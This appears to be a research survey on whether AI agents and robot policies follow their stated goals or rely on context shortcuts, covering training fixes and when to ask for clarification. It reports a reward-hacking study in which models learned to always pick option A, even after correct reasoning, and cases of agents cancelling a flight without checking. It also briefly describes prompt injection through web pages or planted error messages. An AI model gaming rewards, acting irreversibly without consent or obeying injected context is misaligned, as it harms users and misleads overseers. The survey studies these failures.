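*Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) is the closest equivalent for chat models. For each of about 66,000 user requests, GPT-4 Turbo wrote three system messages and a response suited to each message. One message might specify code with little explanation, and another a discussion of the underlying concepts. If the system message counts as the goal input and the request as context, each context comes with three goals.

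Lee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Janus, on these examples and tested it with new system messages. GPT-4 Turbo scored the responses from 1 to 5 on how well they fitted the messages.

| System messages in training | Responses in training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One default message | Generally helpful | 3.87 |
| None | Varied | 4.01 |
| Varied | Varied | 4.17 |

Training on varied responses without the messages that had produced them gave almost half of the improvement. Including the messages gave the rest. This fits the idea that a model learns to use an input when that input explains differences in the correct response.

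It is less clear how much the pairing itself contributed. A version of Janus trained on a third of the examples scored 4.14, almost as high as the full version. If that third contained one message per request, then most of the gain came from varying the messages across requests, and giving each request three messages added little.

In a removal test, Janus did only slightly worse without a system message, but a response can still score well if it is sensible given the request alone. Comparing Janus's responses to the same request under three different system messages is closer to a swap test. Their text overlapped less (0.23) than that of responses from Mistral 7B Instruct (0.26) or GPT-4 Turbo (0.28). However, lower overlap doesn't show that the responses changed in the right way.

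### Unlearning an answer's position

All these studies add varied data before or during the main training, but a designer may discover a shortcut only after training and then try to remove it. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) created this situation in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* by training language models with reinforcement learning on 1,266 multiple-choice maths questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward was correct for every question, but a model could earn it by solving the problem or by always choosing A.

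They then tested the models on 135 questions with the correct answers in random positions. Llama 3.1 8B answered 31% correctly and chose A 94% of the time. When trained with shuffled answers, the same model answered 82% correctly and chose A 26% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did not rely on the shortcut.

Some models could still do the maths. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, correctly worked out that two drinks differed in price by $2, which was option D, and then answered A. A language model acting as judge found correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice in 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's responses. An agent that restates its task and then does something else fails in a similar way.

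To reverse the shortcut, Mishra and colleagues trained the models for another 200 steps with shuffled answers, which completely decorrelates answer and position within the maths problems. The judge's figure for Qwen2.5-3B fell below 1%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B it fell from 43% to 25%, still well above the 11% for the version trained on shuffled answers from the start.

The additional training worked less well outside maths. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A about 72–80% of the time after the biased training. After the additional training, two of its three versions still chose A about 84% of the time. Versions trained only on shuffled answers chose A 24–32% of the time. The bias also persisted in a question about choosing a career, where option A was to earn money by killing people. The biased model chose this option in 84% of 50 attempts, and in 70% after the additional training.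 When the researchers moved the option to B, the model never chose it.

The shortcut therefore spread to other subjects more readily than its correction did, at least in this model, so relying on decorrelated data added late may be risky. But position is an unusually simple cue, 200 steps is little training, and the models had no competing goals to choose between. Mishra and colleagues also compared only 100% of answers at A with random positions, so their results don't show what would have happened if a few answers had been elsewhere from the start.

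### From crossed contexts to uncrossed ones

For language agents, the effect of partial decorrelation depends largely on whether an agent that learns to read its goal in crossed contexts, which appear with several goals, also reads it in contexts that have always come with one goal. Suppose a designer has 100 contexts, pairs 10 of them with ten equally common goals each, and leaves a single goal in the other 90. An agent that always reads its goal has the same training loss as one that reads it only in the 10 crossed contexts, so the loss can't be used to tell them apart. Always reading the goal is arguably simpler, because the agent does not have to recognise which contexts are crossed. But if the agent has already learned to act from the context alone in the other 90, training won't penalise that shortcut.

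The designer could reduce the need for carry-over by spreading the variation across all contexts. Giving every context one alternative goal, used in 6% of its tasks, requires 200 goal-context pairs, compared with 190 for the first design. H(G|C) averages about 0.33 bits in both designs. An agent that ignores the goal now does slightly worse in every training context. However, an agent could learn two routines per context and treat the instruction as a label for choosing between them.

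The evidence on carry-over is mixed. Xing and colleagues' robot coped with object and camera pairs it had never seen. But OpenVLA-OFT's training on LIBERO's crossed Goal suite did not carry over to the other suites. This may partly reflect the difficulty with unpractised instructions that *LangGap* found.

A direct experiment on language agents would keep the number of tasks fixed and vary the share of crossed repositories, for example 0%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The experimenter would then run swap tests in new repositories and in training repositories that had always come with one goal. The agent should already have practised the replacement goals elsewhere, so that a lack of skill could not explain a failure. Both kinds of repository are needed because an agent could read its goal in new repositories and still follow its old habits in familiar ones.

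## Can a changed training objective do what the data cannot?

Changing the training objective can help an agent stay sensitive to its goal when the data pair each context with a single goal, but it can't teach the agent what a different goal would require. The agent has to know that already or learn it from other data. The gains so far are modest. Researchers have tested only one of the methods below on language agents, and it raised average success on held-out tasks by three to six percentage points in fine-tuned models. In robots, success on unfamiliar instructions often stayed low.

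These methods leave the correlated recordings unchanged and compare a model's output under the true goal with its output under another goal or no goal. The entropy bound still applies, because the recordings contain no more information than before. The designer instead adds the assumption that a response recorded for one goal should usually be less likely under a different one.

### Scoring one response under two tasks

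Liu and colleagues, who found that fine-tuned agents often repeat a familiar action after the task has changed, propose a penalty called Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood (TPNLL). For each training example, it works as follows:

1. The program replaces the task with one of the ten most similarly worded tasks in the training set and keeps the context unchanged.
2. It computes the model's average loss per token on the recorded response, once under the true task and once under the replacement. The response includes the agent's reasoning as well as its action.
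3. It divides the loss under the replacement by the loss under the true task. A high ratio means that the response is much harder to predict under the wrong task, so the model's prediction depends on the task.
4. It computes the same ratio for a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning, and adds a penalty if the current ratio is lower.

If ρ is the current ratio and ρ₀ the starting ratio, the total loss is

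loss = ordinary loss + 0.3 × average of max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ)

Suppose the losses start at 0.5 under the true task and 1.0 under the replacement, a ratio of 2. Later in training they are 0.1 and 0.15. The model now predicts the response much better under both tasks, but the ratio has fallen to 1.5. The penalty is log 2 − log 1.5, or about 0.29, and the weight of 0.3 reduces it to 0.09. This is nearly as large as the ordinary loss of 0.1, so training pushes the model strongly to restore the ratio.

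To avoid the penalty, the model would have to raise its loss under the replacement from 0.15 to 0.2. Because the loss is an average over all tokens, the total loss for a 50-token response would have to rise by 2.5. If the whole increase fell on the word "shelf" in "put the book on the shelf", that word would become about 12 times less likely when the task mentions the desk.

The increase could also occur at a word in the reasoning. If an agent begins by restating its task, its response is hard to predict under any other task, whatever the agent does next. The ratio could then stay high even when the action ignores the goal, as when an agent correctly wrote that the cellphones belonged in the safe and then put one in a drawer.

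### Results on held-out tasks

Liu and colleagues tested TPNLL on types of task that were absent from training. In the household simulation ALFWorld, for example, they held out tasks that involve cooling an object or placing two objects. They also tried three other objectives that use the same pairs of tasks:

- "Loss difference" always rewards a larger gap between the two losses, though with diminishing returns.
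- "Fixed margin" demands a gap of at least 0.5 per token for every example.
- "Unlikelihood" directly lowers the probability of each recorded token under the replacement task.

The table shows average success across the three environments, with three training runs per entry.

| Objective | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 42.5% | 47.1% | 36.8% |
| Loss difference | 43.8% | 44.9% | 37.2% |
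| Fixed margin | 45.5% | 43.9% | 39.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 43.5% | 44.8% | 34.8% |
| TPNLL | 47.6% | 52.6% | 40.1% |

TPNLL beat ordinary SFT in all nine combinations of model and environment, which is better evidence than any single result. Some individual gains are within the noise. For example, Qwen3-8B's success in ALFWorld rose from 54.9% to 59.4%, but the three ordinary SFT runs had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The model's gain in ScienceWorld, from 25.4% to 32.3%, was much larger than the variation between runs. TPNLL also made Qwen3-8B less likely to repeat the old action in the swap test.

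The other objectives all made Qwen3-14B worse, possibly because they keep pushing the two losses apart even when the model already distinguishes the tasks well enough. TPNLL stops once the ratio is back at its starting value.

TPNLL therefore does not train the model to become more sensitive to its task than it was before fine-tuning. This suits language models because, as Hewitt and colleagues found, pretraining has often taught them to match responses to instructions. It would help less in a typical robot policy, which has no earlier sensitivity to preserve because, according to Xu and colleagues, designers train the part that produces movements from scratch.

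### When both tasks call for the same action

The choice of replacement task matters a great deal. In ScienceWorld, Qwen3-8B succeeded on 32.3% of held-out tasks with similarly worded replacements, but on only 24.7% with random ones, slightly below ordinary SFT. Random replacements gave results close to ordinary SFT in the other environments too. Liu and colleagues suggest that the recorded response is already unlikely under an unrelated task, so the model learns little from the comparison. For example, an agent can tell that washing a mug won't help it measure a melting point without reading its task carefully.

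But similar tasks are also more likely to have the same correct next action. "Put a clean mug on the shelf" and "put a clean mug in the cabinet" both require the agent to find the mug, pick it up and wash it, so the right action differs only near the end. Liu and colleagues excluded shared steps from their swap test, but they don't describe a similar check for the replacements used in training.

The penalty can count against correct behaviour in a shared step. Suppose the losses on "take the mug to the sink" start at 0.5 and 0.6, a ratio of 1.2, because the untrained model gives the action a slightly lower probability under the cabinet task. A well-trained agent should give the action the same high probability under both tasks. If its loss is 0.1 under both, the ratio is 1 and the penalty is about 0.18 before weighting.

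Comparing the agent with the starting model limits the damage. If the starting model already treats the action as equally suitable for both tasks, the starting ratio is 1 and the agent is not penalized for continuing to treat it that way. The fixed-margin objective would still require the same gap of 0.5 as in every other case.

Raising the penalty's weight from 0.3 to 0.7 increased Qwen3-8B's success to 61.3% in ALFWorld but reduced it to 28.4% in ScienceWorld and 46.9% in the online shop WebShop, where ordinary SFT had reached 47.3%. The drops could be due to wrongly penalised steps, although too much weight on any extra objective can also interfere with learning the task.

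For reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues use a different rule. They randomly select about 30% of the responses that earned less than the average reward for their task and copy each one under a similar task. Training then makes the response less likely under both tasks. The problem of penalising correct behaviour is worse here. If an agent puts the mug in the cabinet when told to use the shelf, training can also penalise that response under a task that asks for the cabinet.

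Qwen3-4B, the only model tested, nevertheless improved. Its success rate on held-out tasks rose from 46.7% to 59.4% in ALFWorld, from 22.3% to 26.7% in ScienceWorld and from 70.4% to 74.5% in WebShop. In the swap test, the share of responses that repeated the old action fell from 12.6% to 8.6% in ALFWorld and from 34.8% to 28.4% in WebShop. Liu and colleagues compared the method only with ordinary reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from changing the task and how much from the additional negative examples.

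### Comparing a robot with its goal-blind version

LangForce, the training method of Lian and colleagues, compares a robot policy with a version of itself that cannot see the instruction. The aim is to increase the log-likelihood ratio between the two, which one can write in two ways:

log [π(a|g,c) / p(a|c)] = log p(g|a,c) − log p(g|c)

Here π is the policy given the goal, and p(a|c) is the policy without it. The right-hand side measures how much the action helps in guessing the instruction. If both policies match the data, its average over the data is I(A;G|C).

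Because of the entropy bound, an exact version of the objective would have the least effect in scenes where the instruction can be guessed from the picture. The shortcut is strongest in those scenes, so they are also where help is most needed.

In practice, Lian and colleagues use an approximation. They add 64 learned tokens, called action queries, to a vision-language model, and pass only the model's output at these positions to the part that generates movements. The model can use only what comes earlier in its input, so the order determines what the queries can encode:

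- In the vision-only branch, the queries come after the images but before the instruction. They learn to predict actions without it.
- In the full branch, the queries come after both. The robot uses only this branch once training is over.

The ratio term rewards the vision-only branch for predicting the instruction better from the images and queries than the model can from the images alone. But the queries are computed from the images, so an ideal predictor would gain nothing from them. The derivation therefore cannot fully explain why the method works.

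Lian and colleagues used a changed training objective to train a robot policy on the BridgeData V2 and Fractal recordings. They tested it on four tasks in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks quite different from the recordings, and the changed objective improved performance.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 55.2% |
| Extra loss for predicting the instruction from the image | 56.9% |
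| Action queries only | 57.5% |
| Both branches, no ratio term | 61.3% |
| Both branches and the ratio term, but no action training for the vision-only branch | 63.3% |
| Full method | 66.5% |

Slightly more than half of the 11.3-point gain remained without the ratio term. Lian and colleagues suggest that a separate vision-only branch absorbs the habits in the data and leaves the full branch freer to use language.

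LangForce raised average success on the RoboCasa tabletop tasks from 47.8% to 52.6%, but some of that improvement probably came from better control of the robot rather than from following instructions more closely. Success stayed at 58.5% on the four tasks of moving an object off a plate, where removing the instruction had done the most harm. It rose from 50.3% to 55.7% on the six tasks that involve closing a drawer, cabinet or microwave, where a goal-blind policy had done better than the original one.

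Lian and colleagues also measured how well each model could guess the instruction from the picture in LIBERO's Goal suite. The average loss was 8.5 per token for the original policy and 9.5 for LangForce, and they interpret LangForce's loss as healthy uncertainty about the task. But the suite has ten equally common tasks, so picking one at random would give a loss of only log 10, or about 2.3, for the whole instruction. Both models were very bad at guessing, so their losses are weak evidence of how much either relied on the scene.

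The tests on a real robot arm are more convincing because several possible targets were in view. After training on 100 demonstrations for each of four vegetables in the same scene, LangForce picked and placed the right one in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the original policy. These demonstrations already paired one scene with four goals, so the result suggests that the objective helps even when the data is decorrelated. When told to pick up a red block after training only on other colours, the robot succeeded in 9 of 30 trials with LangForce and 2 of 30 with the original policy.

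### Amplifying the instruction at run time

Fang and colleagues leave the trained policy alone and change how the robot uses it. Their counterfactual action guidance computes one movement with the instruction and one without, then exaggerates the difference:

guided action = a₀ + ω (a₁ − a₀)

Here a₀ is the movement without the instruction, a₁ is the movement with it, and ω is the guidance strength. Setting ω = 1 gives the ordinary policy.

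Suppose a robot has learned to pick up the cup on its right. Without an instruction, it moves 10 cm to the right. When told to take the cup on the left, it moves 6 cm to the right, so the instruction has some influence but not enough. With a guidance weight of ω = 1.5, the guided movement is 10 + 1.5 × (6 − 10), or 4 cm to the right. With ω = 3, it is 2 cm to the left. If the instruction made no difference, the robot would move 10 cm to the right whatever the value of ω, because guidance only amplifies the difference the instruction makes.

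The movement without an instruction can come from the same policy with a blank instruction, or from a separately trained goal-blind policy. The table shows the results on LIBERO-CF, which assigns new tasks to familiar scenes. Each cell gives success on the instructed task, followed by success on the task the robot originally learned in that scene.

| Model | No guidance | Guidance from a blank instruction | Guidance from a goal-blind policy |
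|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% / 78.6% | 0.9% / 76.3% | 2.1% / 41.0% |
| π0 | 9.6% / 45.0% | 9.6% / 27.6% | 10.4% / 25.8% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% / 60.9% | 16.8% / 43.5% | 21.7% / 36.2% |

Guidance was much better at stopping the old task than at producing the instructed one. For π0.5, the goal-blind policy reduced success on the old task by about 25 points but increased success on the instructed task by less than 9. The robot still completed the old task more often than the instructed one. OpenVLA-OFT completed the old task about half as often as before and almost never completed the instructed one.

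Stronger guidance further reduces the model's tendency to perform the old task, but too much makes its movements inaccurate. Fang and colleagues chose a strength of 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relied more on the scene.

Fine-tuning π0.5 with the instruction randomly left out of some examples made the robot much worse at following instructions. This method is common in image generation, where it lets one model make predictions both with and without a prompt. The robot's success on new tasks in the CF-Spatial suite fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, even with guidance. Training on examples without instructions apparently made the model rely less on them.

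In Fang and colleagues' real-robot tests, the benefit of guidance depended on the robot's existing skill. On four alternative tasks, guidance raised the number of successes in 40 trials from 3 to 8 when the robot had seen no demonstrations of those tasks. The improvement was all on one task, and the other three stayed at zero. With one demonstration of each task, guidance raised successes from 8 to 20, and with two, from 22 to 30. Guidance with one demonstration was almost as good as two demonstrations without guidance. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance cannot create a missing skill.

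A language agent chooses words instead of movements, so guidance would have to change the words' probabilities. Suppose an agent with no task has a 90% chance of putting a book on the shelf and a 10% chance of putting it on the desk. Telling it to use the desk changes these chances to 60% and 40%. Applying the formula to the logarithms of these probabilities with ω = 1.5, then rescaling the resulting probabilities to add up to 100%, raises the desk's chance to 62%. Lian and colleagues tested LangForce only on robots, and Fang and colleagues did the same with guidance, so its value for agents that use browsers or command lines is unknown.

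### Using the instruction in the wrong way

Guidance relies on the instruction pulling the robot in the right direction. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found that it can pull in two directions at once. They moved the target object in familiar LIBERO scenes, put another object in its place, and kept the instruction the same. π0.5 usually reached for the place where the named object had been in training. In this case the instruction strongly influenced the robot, but it did so by triggering a memorised location.

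To see how this happened, Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes by which the instruction can affect movement. In one, the model combines the instruction with the image, which helps it find the named object, and then uses the result to choose a movement. In the other, the instruction affects the movement directly. With neither route blocked, π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route increased it to 64.

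Strengthening the instruction as a whole would increase the model's reliance on the memorised location as well as its ability to find the object. Zhang and colleagues instead amplify the instruction's effect through the image and subtract its direct effect. In a larger test with moved objects, this raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6% to 40.8% without further training.

The same problem could affect any objective that rewards only dependence on the goal, because a robot that recalls a different location for each instruction also depends on its goal.

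### Where the right action comes from

In the earlier example of the agent with the book, the only recording shows the agent putting the book on the shelf. A contrastive objective, which compares the model's output under different goals, can make that action less likely when the task mentions the desk. But the agent could also satisfy the objective by putting the book in a drawer or dropping it on the floor. Neither the recording nor the objective favours the desk over these alternatives.

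A pretrained language model usually knows what "put the book on the desk" means, so lowering the probability that it chooses the shelf may be enough to make it choose the desk. It is less likely to know an unusual command-line tool or a company's own refund procedure. In such cases, the designer has to provide the correct action another way.

Xu and colleagues' robot system gets much of this knowledge from a separate grasping model, trained on a large collection of grasps without instructions. This model proposes ways to pick up the objects in view, and a second component chooses among them according to the instruction. The robot can then pick up an object that was never the target in its own demonstrations.

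*APT* (2026) proposes pretraining the part of the robot policy that generates movements, because this part tends to learn the visual shortcut when it starts from random weights. *LA4VLA* (2026) describes pretraining on instructions and movements without images, so that the policy has no scene to rely on. This can teach general patterns of movement, but the robot still needs vision to locate the right object. The starting model also matters. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports that policies built on different vision-language models varied substantially in how much they relied on shortcuts, even when trained on the same dataset.

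Another approach is to take the missing action from elsewhere in the same dataset. Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, propose a method called CRAFT for robot tasks made up of several steps, such as picking up a cube and putting it on a plate. Suppose the demonstrations include moving a yellow cube to a yellow plate and a green cube to a green plate. CRAFT keeps an image from the first demonstration and changes the instruction to "pick the yellow cube and place it on the green plate". What happens next depends on the current step:

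- If the robot is still picking up the yellow cube, the new instruction doesn't change what it should do now. CRAFT trains it to make the originally recorded movement.
- If the robot is already holding the cube, it now has to go to a different plate. CRAFT finds a demonstration of placing something on the green plate and uses it to teach the model what this step means.

The robot can't copy the movement from the other demonstration, because the plate may be in a different position. CRAFT therefore separates the model's representations of the required step and the scene. It combines the step from the new instruction with the scene from the other demonstration, and trains the model to predict the movement recorded in that demonstration. Yang and colleagues report that this improved success on new combinations of steps for three robot models in simulation, and for one on a real robot.

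CRAFT addresses both main weaknesses of a simple contrast by treating a shared correct action as correct and providing a target when the action should change. In TPNLL, one could similarly identify replacement tasks that share the next step and use them as positive examples.

This would be harder in software. CRAFT assumes that the steps follow a fixed sequence, that each one appears somewhere in the demonstrations, and that changing a later step never changes the current one. The last assumption often fails when an agent books a flight. If the user adds that they will need to check a suitcase, the cheapest ticket may no longer be the right one to select, even though the agent won't add the suitcase until several pages later.

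## Should an agent infer its goal from context at all?

An agent should use context to fill in what its instruction leaves open, but not to overrule a clear instruction. If the instruction and context together don't settle what the user wants, and a wrong guess would have serious consequences, the agent should ask. Current models often go ahead without asking in such cases.

Scene decorrelation treats the link between context and goal as a problem, but people rely on that link whenever they give a short instruction. Someone who types "fix this" in a repository with one failing test expects the agent to find the test. An agent that drew no conclusions from its context would need a much longer instruction.

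### What instructions leave unsaid

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing cannot remove every shortcut and is also undesirable. They cite an estimate that only 12% of the information a text conveys is explicit. Readers supply the rest from common sense and knowledge of the world.

Their example is the question "who is the president of the U.S.?" When they wrote in 2022, the sensible answer was Joe Biden. If the context is the year 2019, the answer is Donald Trump, and if it is the first season of *The West Wing*, the answer is the fictional Jed Bartlet. A model needs the first answer as a fallback when nobody specifies the context. It could not learn this fallback if a designer balanced the training data until all the answers were equally likely.

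Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that fallbacks sometimes fail, as when people assume Istanbul is the capital of Turkey because a country's largest city is often its capital. They do not want models to fall back on social biases, such as links between gender and profession. They also acknowledge that a model might do better to ask than to rely on a fallback.

Their argument applies to scene decorrelation mainly when the designer balances the goals behind vague requests. If a designer pairs a failing test equally often with clear requests to repair the code and clear requests to explain the failure, the agent never has to guess, so it has little reason to change its idea of what people usually want. But if the designer also balances the goals behind vague requests, the agent learns that "look at this test" is as likely to come from someone who wants an explanation as from someone who wants a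 repair, which is probably false.

### Preferences in the state of the world

Context can also reveal wishes that the user would never think to mention. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) points out that people have usually been acting in an environment long before a robot arrives, so the state of the environment reflects what they care about. Suppose a robot has to go to a door and the shortest path runs through a vase. Nobody has told the robot to protect the vase, but it is intact in a room that people use, and they would probably have broken it by now if they didn't care about it. The robot can therefore infer that it should go around the vase.

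"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" presents an algorithm that looks for the preferences that would have made people likely to produce the state the robot sees. The paper tests it in small gridworlds, where the robot already knows how its own actions and people's actions would change the environment.

Software contains many similar clues. If every function in a repository has a test, the owner probably wants a test for the next one too. Such clues mostly concern how to carry out a task, just as the vase affects how the robot should walk but not which door it should go to. An agent can therefore learn a lot from its surroundings without inferring its goal from them.

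Clues from context can mislead, because the state of a computer reflects accidents and neglect as well as the owner's wishes. Two copies of a folder might be a backup the owner wants to keep or a mess they have not yet cleared up.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's own rules come first, followed by instructions from developers and then from users. "Guidelines" come last, and a model may set them aside because of contextual cues, background knowledge or the user's history. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate does not have to add that swearing is allowed.

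The same document gives no authority to instructions in tool outputs or quoted text, unless someone with authority delegates it to them. An agent can therefore learn from a web page which flights are available, but it should not obey an instruction on the page to buy one.

One risk OpenAI describes is that a user says "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes all the files. To avoid such errors, it wants models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". It acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

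Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for its Claude models in 2026. It wants Claude to find the most plausible interpretation of a request, reading it neither too literally nor too liberally. This includes respecting unstated standards, such as keeping a program in its existing language. But Claude should not assume too much about what the user "really" wants, and it should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Both companies thus expect the model to infer goals from context, and largely leave it to judge when a question is worth asking.

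### The case against relying on context

An agent that acts on the usual goal fails exactly when the user wants something unusual, as the goal-blind agent did in the gridworld. The user cannot fix this by writing more precisely, because the agent does not use what the user writes.

An agent that infers the wrong goal can also appear to have succeeded. Suppose an agent repairs the code for a user who only wanted an explanation. The tests pass, and the agent reports success. If the user had wanted to leave a test failing as a record of a known bug, they might not notice the change for weeks. An agent that crashed would do less harm, since the user would know at once that something was wrong.

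Habits can also outlast the conditions that made them sensible. The imagined scheduling assistant that learned to book restaurants would have been right about its user for years, until the pandemic began.

Inferring the goal from context also creates a security problem, because anyone who can change the context can determine the goal. OpenAI mentions malicious instructions hidden in a website, but an attacker might not need to write an instruction. A planted error message could be enough to make an agent "repair" something that isn't broken.

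These are good reasons not to infer the goal from context alone, but they don't justify ignoring context, since an agent can weigh both its context and its instruction.

### Inference and shortcuts in numbers

Bayes' theorem describes how to combine the two. Let A be the goal of repairing the code and B the goal of explaining the failure without changing anything. As before, C is the context and T is the text of the instruction. Then

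P(A|T,C) / P(B|T,C) = [P(A|C) / P(B|C)] × [P(T|A,C) / P(T|B,C)]

The first ratio on the right gives the odds from context alone. The second compares how likely a user would be to write this text if they wanted A and if they wanted B.

Suppose the context makes it 95% likely, or 19 to 1, that the user wants a repair before the agent reads the request. The user then writes, "can you look into this failing test?" People who want an explanation are perhaps twice as likely to write this as people who want a repair. The odds fall to 19 to 2, so the user is still about 90% likely to want a repair.

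Another user writes "explain why this test fails, but don't change any code". If someone who wants an explanation is 200 times as likely to write this as someone who doesn't, the odds become 19 to 200, and an explanation is about 91% likely. The table also includes a case between these two and one with no instruction.

| Instruction | How strongly it favours an explanation | Repair | Explanation | Agent with a context shortcut |
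|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not at all | 95% | 5% | Repairs |
| Vague | 2 to 1 | 90% | 10% | Repairs |
| Fairly specific | 20 to 1 | 49% | 51% | Repairs |
| Clear | 200 to 1 | 9% | 91% | Repairs |

Given the vague instruction, the agent that infers its goal from context and the agent that uses a shortcut both make a repair, which is the best guess. They behave differently only when the instruction is clear, so a swap test should use clear instructions. Otherwise, it will count sensible inference as a failure.

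The calculation also shows how an agent can learn a shortcut by reasoning correctly from bad data. In the bug-fixing dataset SWE-smith, a broken program always comes with a request for a repair. An agent that assumed this held everywhere would consider every other goal impossible, and no instruction could change that. Even a few counterexamples keep the odds finite, so an instruction can still change the agent's conclusion. Decorrelation and inference are therefore compatible, because an agent can learn that users usually, but not always, want a repair.

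### When to defer and when to ask

Under Bayes' theorem, strong evidence from context can outweigh a clear instruction. If the context favoured a repair by 2,000 to 1, the instruction not to repair the code would reduce the odds only to 10 to 1. An agent that followed the more likely goal would then repair the code against the user's instruction.

There are two reasons to defer to the instruction anyway. The agent's estimate of 2,000 to 1 may be wrong, particularly if it comes from training data in which the unusual request rarely appeared. Users also need a reliable way to get something unusual, which they don't have if the agent can override them. OpenAI allows a model to disregard an instruction that it suspects is a mistake. Even then, the agent would usually do better to check with the user than to substitute the goal it finds more likely.

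Whether an agent should ask depends on how much worse a wrong guess is than a question. If a wrong guess is ten times as bad, the agent should ask whenever it has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. In the example with odds of 19 to 1, it would ask if the instruction favoured the initially less likely explanation by between about 2.1 and 171 to 1. The vague and clear instructions in the table fall just outside this range, so the agent would act on both without asking.

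The two errors are rarely equally bad. Suppose an unwanted repair is 20 times as bad as asking the user a question, while an unwanted explanation is only as bad as asking, since the user can request the repair next. After the vague instruction, the expected harm is about 1.9 times that of asking a question if the agent repairs, and about 0.9 times if it explains. The agent should therefore explain first, even though the user probably wants a repair.

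An agent should follow a clear instruction even when the context suggests a different goal. If the instruction is vague, the agent should use context to interpret it, and should ask the user when the remaining doubt would cause more trouble than the question. Sometimes, instead of asking, it can take a harmless first step that doesn't commit it to one interpretation.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking

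Agents often don't meet this standard. When Liu, Lin and colleagues blanked out the task description, agents usually took ordinary actions instead of asking for the task. Two other studies looked at instructions that were present but inadequate.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten mostly older models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which people had labelled ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. The models had to answer the question in one condition and judge whether it was ambiguous in another.

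GPT-4.1 recognised 75.5% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but it asked a clarifying question for only 0.3% of them when asked to answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, for 4.9% of the ambiguous questions. But it also asked for clarification on 5.4% of the unambiguous ones, so ambiguity did not make it more likely to ask.

The gap between recognizing ambiguity and asking about it is probably smaller than these figures suggest. GPT-4.1 also called about 52% of the unambiguous questions ambiguous, so part of its apparent awareness was a tendency to call questions ambiguous whether or not they were. The models had also been told to answer, and because a wrong guess about a film does the user little harm, answering may have been reasonable.

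The effect of context is more relevant to agents. Su and Cardie gave the models Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question, which made their answers more accurate but generally made them even less likely to ask for clarification. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of asking on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. GPT-4o's recognition of ambiguity also fell, from 80.3% to 62.4%, although a few models improved. The passages may have made the questions look answerable without showing which meaning the user intended.

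### Agents that should have held back

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 more recent models on 263 pairs of tool-use tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other differs only in a single change to the instruction, the tools or the environment, and the agent should respond to it by refusing or asking for clarification. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%.

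For tasks that change something, such as sending an email, a program checks whether the agent took the critical action, and a language model judges whether its final message was a refusal or a request for clarification. Both have to be right. For tasks that only require a report, only the language model's judgement counts.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%, while the average was 45.7%. Models were right on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act but only 59.1% of those where they should hold back. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

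Two of the eight categories concern unclear goals most directly. On average, the 17 models passed about 51% of pairs when the instruction lacked a necessary detail and about 39% when the requested action was ambiguous. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 69.4% in the first category but only 33.3% in the second, so an agent that notices a missing detail may still miss that an instruction has two meanings.

Models were no more careful when an error would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that involved changes and 61.8% of tasks that only required a report. An agent that weighed the consequences of a wrong guess should have held back more often in tasks that involved changes. Seven models cancelled a user's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other.

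In tasks where the problem emerged during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool had returned the relevant information. As with the factual questions, models often continued despite having the information, so failing to notice the problem was not the only cause.

The benchmark tests only part of the standard. Liu, Zhang and colleagues count refusals and clarifying questions as equally correct, so their figures do not show how often agents ask. Each task also has a fixed right answer, so the benchmark does not measure whether an agent becomes more willing to guess as the context becomes more informative. Each model attempted each task only once. Language models generated all the tasks, although three people who checked 100 pairs rated 94% to 98% of them well designed.

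Being better at tasks did not make models better at holding back. Within a model, success on one half of a pair was, if anything, slightly associated with failure on the other. Newer Claude and Gemini models held back more reliably than their predecessors, but newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at holding back. Designers may therefore have to train models separately for holding back.

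### Training data with vague and clear instructions

An early experiment suggests that ambiguous training examples can help. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) built a set of simple classification tasks in which each sentence has two features that could determine the label, and the model has to work out which one does. For example, "The researcher is in the museum" mentions both a human and an indoor location. Some instructions named the feature, and others replaced its name with the words "category withheld".

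When the instruction named the feature and came with one example of each label, people made almost no mistakes. The best models trained on human feedback came close, but davinci, a large model without that training, did poorly. Davinci also did worse than the best models in another test, where the models had to identify the feature from up to 20 labelled examples.

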